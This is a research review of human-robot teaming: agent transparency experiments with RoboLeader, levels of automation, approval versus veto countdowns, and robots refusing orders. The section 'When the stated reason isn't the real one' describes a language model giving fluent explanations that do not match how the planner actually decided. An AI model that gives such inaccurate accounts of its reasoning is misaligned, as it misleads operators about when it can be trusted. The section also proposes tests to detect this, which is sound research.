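Selection makes most sense when many people apply, training is expensive and trainees who fail do so late. The US Navy has spent about $250,000 on each student pilot by the time they reach primary flight training, and 15% to 20% of trainees drop out at some stage. If better tests cut the dropout rate by five percentage points among 1,100 trainees, and each dropout had cost $250,000, the Navy would save nearly $14 million a year. A company that trains drone roof inspectors in a week has much less to gain. It could judge applicants on an hour of flying the drone.

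A police force or fire brigade usually has to work with the people it already employs, so practice on the actual equipment is more useful to it than a personality questionnaire. Ten minutes of practice made a noticeable difference in the headset experiment with three robots. Test scores can still help an instructor decide who needs more practice.

Improving the display should come first when many people with different abilities use the same system or when staff change often. A better display also helps skilled operators when they are tired or busy, especially with routine conversions such as transferring a target from a camera picture to a map.

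Operators need training as well as a good display if their aid can fail, for example because a steel building disturbs a robot's compass. They should regularly practise with the aid switched off, and employers should judge whether they are ready by how well they perform without it.

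## Does it help when a robot shows its reasons?

Transparency is the extent to which a machine shows its plans, reasons, predictions and uncertainty. Operators should find it easier to judge a machine's advice if they can see the reasons for it, because these may show that the advice is sound or that it fails to account for something. But operators need time to read them, and could also follow bad advice if the reasons for it are convincing.

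### What, why and what next

In 2014, Jessie Chen and her colleagues proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which sets out what an agent should show its operator. Bhaskara (2017) explains in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* that the model adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to cases where the operator also has to keep track of an agent. Level 1 covers the agent's status, goal and proposed action. Level 2 covers its reasons, including the limits and trade-offs it considered. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is.

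Suppose RoboLeader sends a convoy's operator this message: "Turn left at the next junction and rejoin the main road after the bridge. An hour ago, a patrol reported a possible bomb on the main road. The detour should add six minutes, but nobody has checked the bridge since this morning." The first sentence gives the proposed action (Level 1), the second the reason (Level 2), and the third the expected result and the main uncertainty (Level 3).

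Chen and her colleagues did not think every message needed all three levels. An operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its expected result, though Bhaskara notes that nobody had tested this. The model also doesn't specify how much to show within a level. For example, the message above gives one reason, but the planner's choice may have depended on ten. A later paper, *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, extends the model to two-way transparency, on the grounds that teammates need to understand each other.

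### Choosing between two plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model with people who directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, an agent offered two plans and recommended one. Its recommendation was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted. Each participant did eight missions at each of three transparency levels.

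At the lowest level, people saw only the plans, such as which boat would search which sector. The middle level added reasons, in a text box and in a wheel-shaped diagram whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The highest level added uncertainty, shown by see-through wedges and icons and by notes, such as one saying that the effect of fog on speed was unknown. The percentages below come from Bhaskara's review, and those in the first column are calculated from the increases it reports.

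| | Plans only | Plans and reasons | Plans, reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |

In eight missions, people made about 5.5 good decisions when they saw only the plans, 6.4 when they also saw the reasons, and 6.9 when they saw the uncertainty as well. People who saw only the plans did only slightly better than if they had accepted every recommendation, which would have produced five good decisions. Seeing the reasons helped people both accept good advice and reject bad advice. Seeing the uncertainty mainly helped them reject bad advice, since the rise in correct acceptances from 87% to 89% was not significant.

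The two rows together show that people became better at telling the agent's good advice from its bad advice when it gave its reasons. If the reasons had only made the agent more persuasive, people would have accepted more of both.

Response times and workload did not increase with transparency. However, participants monitored the vehicles and read intelligence messages before they received each mission's objective, so they may have had little else to do while they compared the plans. An operator with four robots moving at once could find it harder to fit in the extra reading.

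### How much of its reasoning should RoboLeader show?

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether there is a point at which showing more of an agent's reasoning does harm. It reports two experiments with 60 people each, with an average age of about 21. Each person supervised a convoy of three vehicles, watched for threats and answered questions from command. The agent, RoboLeader, suggested a change of route 18 times over three half-hour missions, and was wrong six times. Messages from command contained all the information people needed to notice the errors, such as a report that a hazard had cleared.

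The researchers randomly assigned 20 people to each of three versions of RoboLeader. The first only recommended a change of route. The second also gave the reason, such as dense fog. The third gave the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report.

In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the convoy's current route. In the second, it also showed hazards on the suggested route, and RoboLeader's reasons became longer. They listed every hazard on both routes and marked each as high, medium or low in importance. The averages were:

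| | Recommendation only | With reasons | With reasons and age of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Trust rating (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
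| Trust rating (12 to 84) | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

In the first experiment, people accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions, by about two-thirds, when RoboLeader gave a reason, and they did not reject significantly more correct ones. Adding the age of the report significantly reduced this benefit, undoing most of it. People made the fewest mistakes with the version that gave only a reason, but they also trusted it least, although trust differed significantly only from the version that added the report's age. Workload ratings did not differ significantly.

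Wright and colleagues conclude that showing some reasoning deters complacency but showing too much can bring it back, because people feel overwhelmed or don't know what to make of the information. Overload explains the first experiment poorly, since the third version added only a few characters to a one-line message, and its users felt less time pressure than those who saw the reason alone (46 versus 62 on a 100-point scale).

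Confusion is more likely, because the researchers told people what the number of hours meant but not how to use it. If a report of fog is old, the fog may have lifted, but the age of a bomb report may matter very little, since a bomb can stay in place for days. The experiment is therefore better evidence against showing people a figure they haven't been taught to use than against showing them a lot of reasoning.

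### Complacency or caution?

Wright and colleagues count accepting a wrong suggestion as complacent behaviour, but in the first experiment it could also have been caution. They had told people that the suggested route was at least as safe as the original. Accepting a needless detour therefore added no danger, while wrongly rejecting a detour kept the convoy on a road with a real threat, so people who were unsure had good reason to accept.

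Speed seems to be a poor measure of complacency here, although the researchers also treat quick decisions as a possible sign of it. In the first experiment, when RoboLeader gave only the reason, people accepted the fewest wrong suggestions but accepted them fastest (in 6.1 seconds on average, compared with about 8 in the other two groups). That average covers just 11 people, because the other nine in the group never accepted a wrong suggestion.

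In the second experiment, RoboLeader's reasons made no significant difference to either kind of mistake. Overall performance was almost identical in the three groups, at 13.2, 13.3 and 13.4 correct decisions out of 18, and the two groups that saw reasons both took 12.5 seconds on average. Only the times for mistaken decisions were shorter with the third version, and that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.055). Wright and colleagues nevertheless write that the age of the reports appeared to encourage complacency, citing worse performance and shorter decision times.

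They also suggest that giving operators more information about their surroundings may offset the harm done by confusing reasons. People accepted far fewer wrong suggestions in the second experiment, even when shown no reasons, but they also rejected many more right ones. When shown only RoboLeader's recommendation, they rejected an average of 3.6 of the 18 suggestions in the first experiment and 8.75 in the second, when the correct number was six. The fuller map seems to have led people to reject too many suggestions instead of accepting too many, and the share of correct decisions did not improve. In the first experiment, people who saw reasons without the age of the report rejected an average of 6.0 suggestions, almost exactly the right number.

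This comparison involves different people and somewhat different decisions, since weighing two routes is harder than deciding whether to leave one. But it shows why researchers should report both kinds of mistake. Counting only wrong acceptances would make the second experiment look like a great success.

Long explanations may also have led people to find fewer targets in the second experiment. They found 47.7 on average when RoboLeader gave reasons and 40.3 when it also gave the age of every report (p = 0.052). The difference could be larger in practice, because the simulation paused while people decided whether to accept a suggestion, whereas real vehicles would have kept moving.

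### Who accepted bad advice?

Wright and colleagues gave all participants a questionnaire about attitudes to automation that is meant to measure potential for complacency. In the first experiment, scores were not significantly related to how often people rejected bad suggestions. In the second, people with low scores rejected more of them (p = 0.008). This gap appeared only in the two groups that saw reasons, but the interaction was not significant. The pattern suggests that less complacent people make better use of explanations, though the gap may have been just as large without reasons.

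The questionnaire may not measure complacency. In the second experiment, people with high scores also rejected more of RoboLeader's good suggestions and trusted it less, the opposite of what a complacent person would do. They seem to have just made more mistakes of both kinds.

Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, had a more plausible connection with accepting wrong suggestions. The researchers measured it by having people remember letters while judging whether sentences made sense. In the second experiment, people with worse scores accepted more wrong suggestions (p = 0.029), perhaps because they had trouble comparing two routes and several hazards at once. But working memory explained only about 8% of the variation and was not a significant predictor in the first experiment.

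The results for spatial ability were similarly inconsistent. When the robot showed its reasons but not the ages of its reports, people who did well on the cube test made better route decisions in the first experiment, but cube test scores made no significant difference to route decisions in the second. In the second experiment, people who did well on the orientation test made somewhat better decisions. The experiments covered so many traits, outcomes and versions that some of these results are probably due to chance. Neither experiment gives an employer good grounds for showing explanations to some operators and not to others.

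### Reasons usually help, extra detail sometimes does

Bhaskara reviewed five transparency studies, including those of Mercado and Wright. Most clearly, giving reasons improved performance, usually without slowing people down or increasing their workload. Adding predictions or information about uncertainty had mixed effects. The review compares the results study by study and does not calculate an average effect. Chen co-authored at least four of the five studies, so they are not fully independent.

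In one of the five studies, by Wright and others in 2015, people chose routes for a team of soldiers and a robot. They wasted the most fuel when they saw only basic information about the routes, but they used more fuel when they saw reasons and predictions than when they saw reasons alone. This was the only one of the five studies in which extra information slowed people down.

In another study, Selkowitz and colleagues had people monitor a robot that travelled with a squad of soldiers. Red blocks on the display showed how much of its resources the robot expected to use, and half-transparent blocks showed that it might use more. People understood the robot's reasoning best, predicted its next steps best and trusted it most when the display showed its reasons and predictions but not its uncertainty. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues,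 2017) also reports that adding uncertainty did not increase trust further. Selkowitz co-wrote that paper, so it may not be independent evidence.

An interface should show uncertainty even if doing so doesn't increase trust or people find it annoying. An operator who learns that a plan may fail ought to feel less comfortable about it. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) describes tests of another interface for managing unmanned vehicles. People performed better when it showed uncertainty, though they seemed to find it less pleasant to use. In Mercado's experiment, showing uncertainty raised correct rejections to 81%.

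Showing people a robot's uncertainty probably helps most when they can tell from it what to check. If they read that fog may slow a drone, they can check whether the plan still works with a slower drone. They have no such obvious check to make when they see only the number of hours since a report.

### Does the robot's manner matter?

Robots can also ask questions. *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022) studied a simulated task in which a robot searched a building while its human partner identified people outside. When the robot detected someone, it asked its partner whether it had judged that person correctly. If it hadn't, the partner chose a correction from a list. The display also showed the robot's goal and its estimate of its partner's goal.

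Each of the 32 participants worked with either a directive robot (dominant and precise) or a non-directive one (friendly and tactful), under both high and low task load. Task load affected performance more than style did, though style made some difference to response times and workload. The researchers suspect that this was because the two styles gave people different feedback, which would mean that what the robot told people mattered, not just its manner.

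The researchers had to compare two small groups to measure the effect of style, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. The experiment suggests that designers should reduce an overloaded operator's work before they improve the robot's phrasing, but it can't show that phrasing is unimportant.

The way a robot phrases a suggestion can affect whether people follow it, regardless of whether the suggestion is good, and this effect may also differ between countries. Wright and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Rau and colleagues in which Chinese participants accepted more suggestions from a robot that made them indirectly, while German participants were less likely to follow such a robot.

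In a 2003 study by Fong and colleagues, people steering a robot through a congested area could ask it about its status and progress, but none did. They thought they could tell how it was doing from its behaviour, although some misunderstood how it worked. Many operators may therefore never see a robot's reasons if the display shows them only on request.

### When the stated reason isn't the real one

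In the convoy experiments, RoboLeader gave its reasons in short, standard statements about hazards on the map. In Mercado's experiment, the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. A robot can now use a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to explain itself in fluent sentences and answer follow-up questions. Such an explanation can sound right without describing how the robot reached its decision, especially if one program plans the route and another writes the explanation.

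For example, the first version of RoboLeader picked junctions by their distance from the destination. A language model given the finished route and asked why it avoids the market might answer that the market is crowded. The operator might be able to confirm this on a robot's camera, but the camera could not show that the planner had not used any information about crowds. An operator who believed the explanation would expect RoboLeader to avoid crowds in future and might not notice when its next detour went through one.

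An operator judging a single route doesn't need to know what the planner was calculating. If the market really is crowded, that is a good reason to avoid it. But operators also use explanations to learn when they can leave a robot alone, and for that they need to know what the robot actually takes into account.

Engineers can reduce the problem by having the planner record the facts and rules that determined the route, and using the language model only to put that record into words. They can then test whether the explanation matches the decision. If the explanation gives a reported bomb as the reason for the detour, they can delete the report and run the planner again. If the planner then keeps to the main road, the report made the difference. If it still takes the detour, the explanation is at best incomplete. A fog report alone might have been enough to cause the detour, so the route would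 change only if the engineers deleted both reports.

Besides testing the machine, researchers need to test how explanations affect operators, and trust ratings are a bad way to do it. In the first convoy experiment, people who used the version with the highest trust ratings accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as people who saw only the reason. Wright and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people trusted a more transparent agent more and found it more intelligent and human-like. Fluent language could plausibly have the same effects, whether or not the explanation is accurate.

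Even when people make more correct decisions with an explanation, it may not have helped them tell good recommendations from bad ones. Suppose an explanation contains no useful information but makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation. In Mercado's missions, where the agent was right five times out of eight, people would accept 0.5 more good recommendations and 0.3 more bad ones per eight missions. They would make 0.2 more correct decisions overall but catch fewer of the agent's errors. Correct decisions would increase in this way with any agent that is right more than half the time.

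How often people reject bad advice is therefore the better test. Participants in Mercado's study and in the first convoy experiment rejected more bad advice when they saw reasons, so they must have learned something useful from them. But those reasons were accurate. To test the effect of fluent but inaccurate explanations, researchers could give one group the planner's real reasons and another group equally well-written reasons that had no influence on the plan. If both groups accept the same bad advice, the explanations are only making the robot more persuasive.

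### What should the display contain?

The display should show the proposed action on the map and the one or two facts that determined the robot's choice. Each fact should come with its source, so that the operator can check it against a camera or a message. The display should show a report's age only if operators have learned what to do with that information. A message such as "this report is six hours old, so ask command whether the fog has cleared" would be clearer than the age alone.

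Designers could also show what information the agent left out. Mercado's agent gave bad advice because it lacked outside information, and people using RoboLeader had to notice messages from command that overruled its suggestions. A line such as "this route does not reflect messages from command" would point the operator to the likely error. Neither experiment tested such a line, but it would be easy to try.

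The robot should show the expected result and the main uncertainty without being asked. The full list of hazards and their weights can stay behind a button, particularly when the operator has other robots to watch. The robot should probably also describe the situation rather than give orders. *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat et al., 2022) found that descriptive explanations had a more positive effect on people than prescriptive ones.

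Designers should test the display while the vehicles keep moving and include cases where the agent is wrong. They should count both the bad suggestions operators accept and the good ones they reject. If a language model writes the text, the tests should also include cases where it gives a false reason for a good route, because an operator who judges only the route won't notice the error.

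## How should decisions be divided between operator and robot?

Seeing a robot's reasons helps an operator only if the operator can still change the robot's decision. That depends on which parts of the task the robot does, whether it waits for a response before acting, and what it does if no response comes.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work that machines can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of autonomy, so a machine can gather and analyse information by itself but leave the choice to a person. Designers often use a ten-level scale for the choice of action. In the version in Chen and colleagues' 2010 review, the computer suggests one option at level 4 and carries it out with the operator's approval at level 5. At level 6 the operator has a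 limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the operator.

When an intelligence message closes part of the map, the work of re-routing a robot with RoboLeader divides up like this:

| Stage | What happens | Level of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The message arrives and the closed area appears on the map | High |
| Analysing it | RoboLeader works out which routes cross the area | High |
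| Choosing an action | RoboLeader draws one detour, which the operator accepts or changes | Medium (level 5) |
| Carrying it out | The robot drives the new route | High |

A single number for the whole system would not show that the operator has a say at only one stage, or that RoboLeader left the search for targets to the operator.

Tasks also depend on one another. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, describe drone control as a set of nested loops, with flying the aircraft innermost, then navigation, then the mission. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too. An operator who has to fly by hand also has little attention left for the mission, so flying has to be automated before one person can run several drones.

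### What a scale of levels leaves out

The scale describes how much of a decision belongs to the person and how much to the machine. Critics object that the two depend on each other throughout a task. Chen and colleagues cite several researchers, including Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who think designers should concentrate on how operator and machine interact. For example, two route planners could both be at level 5, although one lets the operator drag the detour to another street and the other lets the operator only accept or reject it. The scale doesn't distinguish between them, but an operator who knows that one street is flooded can move the detour only with the first planner.

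The same review describes a 2008 study by Stubbs and colleagues in which people explored an area with simulated robots. Some had a "robot proxy" that helped with planning and supervised the simpler robots. They worked more efficiently and understood more accurately what the robots could do than people without the proxy. More automation therefore went together with better understanding, which is hard to explain if a higher level of automation simply means that the operator is less involved.

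*Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) defends the framework as a model of trade-offs. Automating later stages, or automating any stage more fully, gives a higher "degree of automation". This should improve routine performance and reduce workload, but leave the operator worse prepared when the automation fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments supports it.

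Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such models are much use to designers, because the models predicted little about how well people performed in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, reply that Jamieson and Skraaning's 2019 study found no effect of the degree of automation but didn't properly test the lumberjack effect. A proper test has to include automation failures, since the predicted harm appears only then. The framework is still useful for describing a design and asking what will happen when it fails, but not for choosing which of two level 5 planners to build.

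### What happens if the operator says nothing?

Designers have several ways to share out a decision, and they differ most when the operator doesn't respond:

| Arrangement | Who starts an action | Who can stop or change it | If the operator does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The operator, by accepting the machine's proposal | The operator | The proposed action does not happen |
| Veto | The machine, when a countdown ends | The operator, until the countdown ends | The action goes ahead |
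| Plays | The operator, by calling a named routine | The operator; the machine adjusts details within the routine | A routine already under way continues, and no new one starts |
| Mixed initiative | Either | Either, within rules set beforehand | Depends on the rules, which must cover this case |
| Adaptive autonomy | The system, when a trigger such as high workload occurs | The operator, if the design includes an override | The machine takes over the task |

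An operator may be silent because they agree, because they are busy with another robot, or because the radio has failed. A robot that needs approval before acting will wait in all three cases, whereas one that acts unless vetoed will go ahead.

The better default depends on how often the robot is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the operator misses 100 proposals, of which 90 are sound. If the robot needs approval to act, 90 good actions don't happen, whereas if it acts unless vetoed, 10 bad ones do. The veto scheme does less harm only if a bad action is less than nine times as harmful as the loss of a good one. It would suit a robot that brakes for obstacles, since a needless stop usually causes a delay of a few seconds, but not one that fires weapons, unless that robot were right far more often.

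### Approval against veto

Experiments haven't clearly shown which arrangement works better. Cummings and Mitchell cite two studies by Ruff and colleagues with up to four simulated drones. In the 2002 study, people performed best and had the best situation awareness when the automation needed their approval, but a 2004 follow-up found no difference.

In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, 12 people each ran four aircraft in a bombing simulation. Only the veto aid fired the weapons by itself, and operators using the other three aids fired them themselves. Commanders sometimes cancelled a target by text message, and an operator who overlooked the message could destroy the target by mistake. This happened seven times in the harder session, out of at most about 36 opportunities, and once in the easier session, out of about 24.

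People with the veto aid destroyed more cancelled targets than people with two of the other aids, even though they tended to score highest on questions about the current situation. Cummings and Mitchell see these mistakes as a sign of automation bias. But people with the most basic aid, who did all the firing by hand, also made more of them, so automation bias can't be the whole explanation. With three people per aid, none of the differences in mistakes was statistically significant.

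The overall scores don't track the level of automation either. In the harder session, the veto aid (level 6) did about as well as the two simplest aids (levels 1 and 2), while the aid that recommended schedule changes (level 4) did significantly worse. Cummings and Mitchell attribute this to the level 4 aid's design, which shaded future busy periods on the timeline. Under pressure, people treated a problem 15 minutes away as being as certain as one 5 minutes away. The level 4 aid was the closest the experiment came to testing approval, but it made recommendations about the schedule, not firing, so the experiment never tested approval and veto on the same decision.

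Requiring approval also fails when people approve bad advice. In a 2008 experiment by Manzey and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues describe, about half of the participants followed an automated system's wrong fault diagnosis. Participants who had used the highest level of automation also did worse when they returned to manual work. Manzey and colleagues recommended medium levels of automation where operators need to keep their manual skills.

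### Eight seconds to veto

A veto is worth something only if the operator can use it in time. Suppose a robot announces that it will turn into a side street in 8 seconds unless the operator objects. The operator takes 3 seconds to notice the message, 6 to understand why the turn is a mistake and 2 to respond:

time needed = 3 + 6 + 2 = 11 seconds

If an operator's veto arrives 3 seconds after the robot has turned, the operator had the right to stop the turn but not the practical ability, and so did not really have decision authority.

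Extending the window to 11 seconds isn't enough if these times are averages. If the total is normally distributed with a mean of 11 seconds and a standard deviation of 3 seconds, the operator would be in time in half of cases with an 11-second window and in only 16% with an 8-second window. To reach 95%, the window would have to last about 16 seconds.

This is harder with several robots. If two countdowns start together, the operator finishes with one robot after 11 seconds and then needs another 8 to understand and answer the other. The second robot therefore waits 19 seconds for an answer, even if the operator noticed both messages at the start.

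A "hold" button would help, because the operator can press it before they understand the situation. Noticing the message and pressing the button takes 3 + 2 = 5 seconds, which leaves 3 seconds to spare, and the operator can then take as long as they need to decide. However, cautious operators will also delay many sound actions. Designers can also reserve short countdowns for actions that the operator can undo, such as driving into a side street, rather than irreversible ones, such as launching a missile.

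More time doesn't help an operator who sees no reason to object. Operators with the veto aid in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment had up to 30 seconds before each shot, but they had to connect the countdown with a text message that might have arrived minutes earlier. A line beside the countdown saying "command cancelled this target" would have helped them more than another 10 seconds. But if the software could read the message well enough to show that line, it could also cancel the shot.

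### Delegating with plays

Under approval and veto, the operator judges actions one by one as they come up. Delegation lets them settle many of these decisions beforehand. *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation delegation interfaces* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) bases delegation on a sports team's playbook, in which a short call starts a routine everyone has learned. The operator and the machine share a model of how the task breaks down into smaller tasks, so the operator can call "watch this road" and leave the rest to the machine, or also specify which drone should go and how it should fly.

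*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision of multiple robots* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments that tested the idea in a simulated game of capture the flag. People supervised up to eight robots against a team of the same size, using plays, manual waypoints or both. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that the flexible interface improved performance.

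A more realistic test had a less clear result. In *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018) had six pairs of young men share three or five simulated drones in eight-minute missions. They had to mark civilian vehicles, track military ones, attack any that turned out to be armed, and answer messages. Each pair tried three versions of the controls. One was fully manual, and another had tools for managing the cameras, such as a link that kept two cameras pointed at the same spot. The third had plays for watching a place, patrolling a road and preparing an attack. The attack play aimed the cameras and put the laser and a missile on standby, but the operator still had to fire.

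| | By hand | Camera tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (share of maximum) | 62% | 48% | 66% |
| Accuracy in attacking armed vehicles | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Time to attack in the city (seconds) | 64.5 | 32.2 | 33.1 |
| Accuracy in marking civilian vehicles | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Response rate to messages | 64% | 54% | 55% |

Plays did not score significantly higher overall than working by hand, although the abstract presents them as the best version. They did help with the jobs Fern and colleagues had written them for. They halved the time needed for an attack in the city and made people significantly more accurate at marking civilians, probably because the drones were already watching the right place. Workload ratings did not differ significantly.

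Participants rated the camera tools and the plays equally useful, at 6.75 out of 7, although the camera tools significantly lowered their overall score. An employer who relied on operators' ratings to choose between these interfaces could easily have bought the wrong one. All the participants played video games for at least ten hours a week, so people with less practice at quick manual control might gain more from plays.

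### Should the computer choose the next robot?

An operator with eight robots also has to decide which one to help next. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, tried to have a computer make this decision. They reused the eight-minute maze task, where the score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots left inside.

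The researchers built a model using data from 16 earlier participants and used it to search for the best schedule of priorities. Each minute, the operator could rank the robots' possible states (such as waiting for a destination or ready to pick up an object) in 24 ways, so there were 24⁸, or about 110 billion, possible schedules over eight minutes. The model predicted that people with eight robots would score nearly three points more if they followed the best schedule it found.

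Twelve other people then tried three versions of the interface, each with eight robots. In the first, they chose the next robot themselves. In the second, they chose with the computer's recommendations highlighted. In the third, they pressed "next" and got whichever robot the computer picked. The predicted gain did not appear. Average scores were lowest when the computer chose, though the three versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.609). The analysis seems to have treated the 36 missions as if 36 different people had done them, which would make any real difference harder to detect.

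One reason for the failure was that people spent 1.6 seconds longer on each robot when the computer chose it than when they chose it themselves. They sometimes had to find out what was going on with a robot they had not been thinking about, as Olsen and Goodrich had suspected they would. A computer upgrade also made the model less accurate, because it made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive and cut visual search time from 20 seconds to 15. Once the researchers entered the correct times, the model's predictions were reasonably good, but in a real mission nobody would have known them in advance.

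Crandall and colleagues conclude that predictions should guide an operator's attention instead of dictating it. Eight of the 12 participants liked the highlighted recommendations best, and several said the highlights alerted them to a robot they might have missed. Eight liked the automatic choice least, although it lowered their workload ratings. Participants followed the highlighted recommendations only about 60% of the time, and would have picked the same robots about 50% of the time without them.

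The scores don't show that guidance works better than either alternative. The better argument for guidance is that any such model will sometimes be wrong, and an operator who can ignore a bad recommendation loses less than one who has to follow it.

### Shifting control during a mission

Adaptive autonomy changes who does a task during a mission, usually by giving the machine more to do when the operator seems overloaded. Lyons and colleagues point out that the machine has little discretion in this. A designer or operator sets the trigger and the response beforehand, and the system only detects the trigger.

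Barnes and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which people monitored ground robots, looked for targets in drone video, answered messages and watched for symbols that moved on a map. If they missed a movement, a target-recognition aid switched on. People did better this way than when the aid was always on or when they had to find targets without it. Barnes and colleagues report generally consistent results from five experiments but don't give sample sizes. Part-time help may be good for people's attention whenever it comes, so to find out whether the trigger itself was useful, researchers would also need a group whose aid was on for the same amount of time but at random moments.

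Designers also have to decide when the help should stop. Suppose an aid switches on when workload goes above 70 on a 100-point scale, switches off below 70, and lowers workload by 15 points. If an operator's workload is 75, the aid switches on and lowers it to 60. The aid then switches off, workload returns to 75, and the cycle repeats. If the aid instead stays on until workload falls below 50, it switches off only when workload without it would be below 65, which is too low to switch it back on.

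Operators can also miss the switch, as the pilots in the 2001 cockpit study nearly always did. An adaptive system should therefore announce every change, but the announcements interrupt people when they are busiest.

Overloaded operators sometimes reduce their own work. In Cummings and Mitchell's harder session, one person concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six targets. A comparison of two people is weak evidence, but it suggests that a machine might help more by temporarily taking over a whole aircraft than by doing a small part of the work on each one.

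Handing over control can cause problems even between people. In the University of Central Florida experiments that Barnes and colleagues summarise, teams did better when the operators of a drone and a ground robot could share images. When they could also hand over control of their cameras, performance fell and workload rose. The researchers thought unfamiliar viewpoints were partly responsible, and short training on how the ground and aerial views relate improved performance.

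In a mixed-initiative system, either the operator or the robot can start a change. Several systems from 2026 partly work this way. With FleetScape, the pilot can take over a drone. A Waymo car can start an exchange with remote staff, and it makes the final decision on the manoeuvre. Webb and Hunt's framework would shift control when people's trust doesn't suit the task. Neither the FleetScape study nor Webb and Hunt's work shows that shifting control improves results.

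### When a robot refuses an order

A car that rejects a remote worker's advice is in effect overriding a person's instruction. This reverses the veto arrangement, because the person starts the action and the car can stop it.

Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz proposed in 2015 that before obeying an order, a robot should check whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is able to do it, whether this is the right time, whether the speaker is entitled to give the order and whether the action is permissible. In a demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot near the edge of a table to walk forward. The robot refused, explaining that this was unsafe, but obeyed once the person promised to catch it. Giving a reason made the refusal useful because the person could respond with information the robot lacked.

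Designers can have a robot refuse a questionable order, ask for confirmation, or obey but give a warning. Refusal makes sense when the robot can't carry out the order or when no legitimate purpose could justify it. In most other cases, asking is better because the operator may have information the robot lacks. The robot also needs a default in case nobody answers. If its sensors show that a bridge is damaged, it can wait on the near side, but under fire, waiting may put it in more danger than crossing.

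A robot that questions mistaken orders may also question sound ones. Suppose one order in 100 is a mistake, and the robot questions 90% of the mistaken orders and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 orders it will question about 58, and only 9 of those will be mistakes. If the operator needs 11 seconds for each question, as in the veto example, the questions take nearly 11 minutes in total, or about 72 seconds for each mistake they catch. That delay is worth accepting to keep a robot off a bridge that might collapse. But an operator who has answered "yes, continue" to five needless questions may answer the sixth without reading it.

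## Does a person with the final say control what happens?

An operator who clicks "yes, continue" without reading the question has the final say formally but not in practice. To have real authority, the operator needs enough time to understand the situation and respond, and a control that stops or changes the action. They also need information that would reveal a mistake, preferably from a source other than the machine that may be making it, and the skill to recognise the mistake. Finally, they need the freedom to refuse, which they don't have if their orders, training or managers push them to agree.

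Authority can fail if any one of these five conditions is missing. If each held in 90% of emergencies, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 59%. Official inquiries into the Patriot missile losses of 2003 and a test-car death in 2018 give enough detail to check each condition.

### One minute to identify a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. Patriot is an air-defence system whose software classifies the objects on its radar. The battery's crew were using it to watch for Iraqi ballistic missiles.

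The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. A symbol on the crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent a signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code, but got no reply. They had about one minute to decide and fired, as their self-defence rules allowed.

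The symbol was wrong because the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The aircraft didn't answer because its identification system had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The battery had not loaded a second, unencrypted set of codes that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

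The crew could have prevented the accident by holding their fire, but they had almost no information that could have contradicted the screen. Their training had covered generic threats, not false alarms, and had taught them to engage early and trust the system, which left them little freedom to refuse. The inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if they had waited. They couldn't have known that, and if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them.

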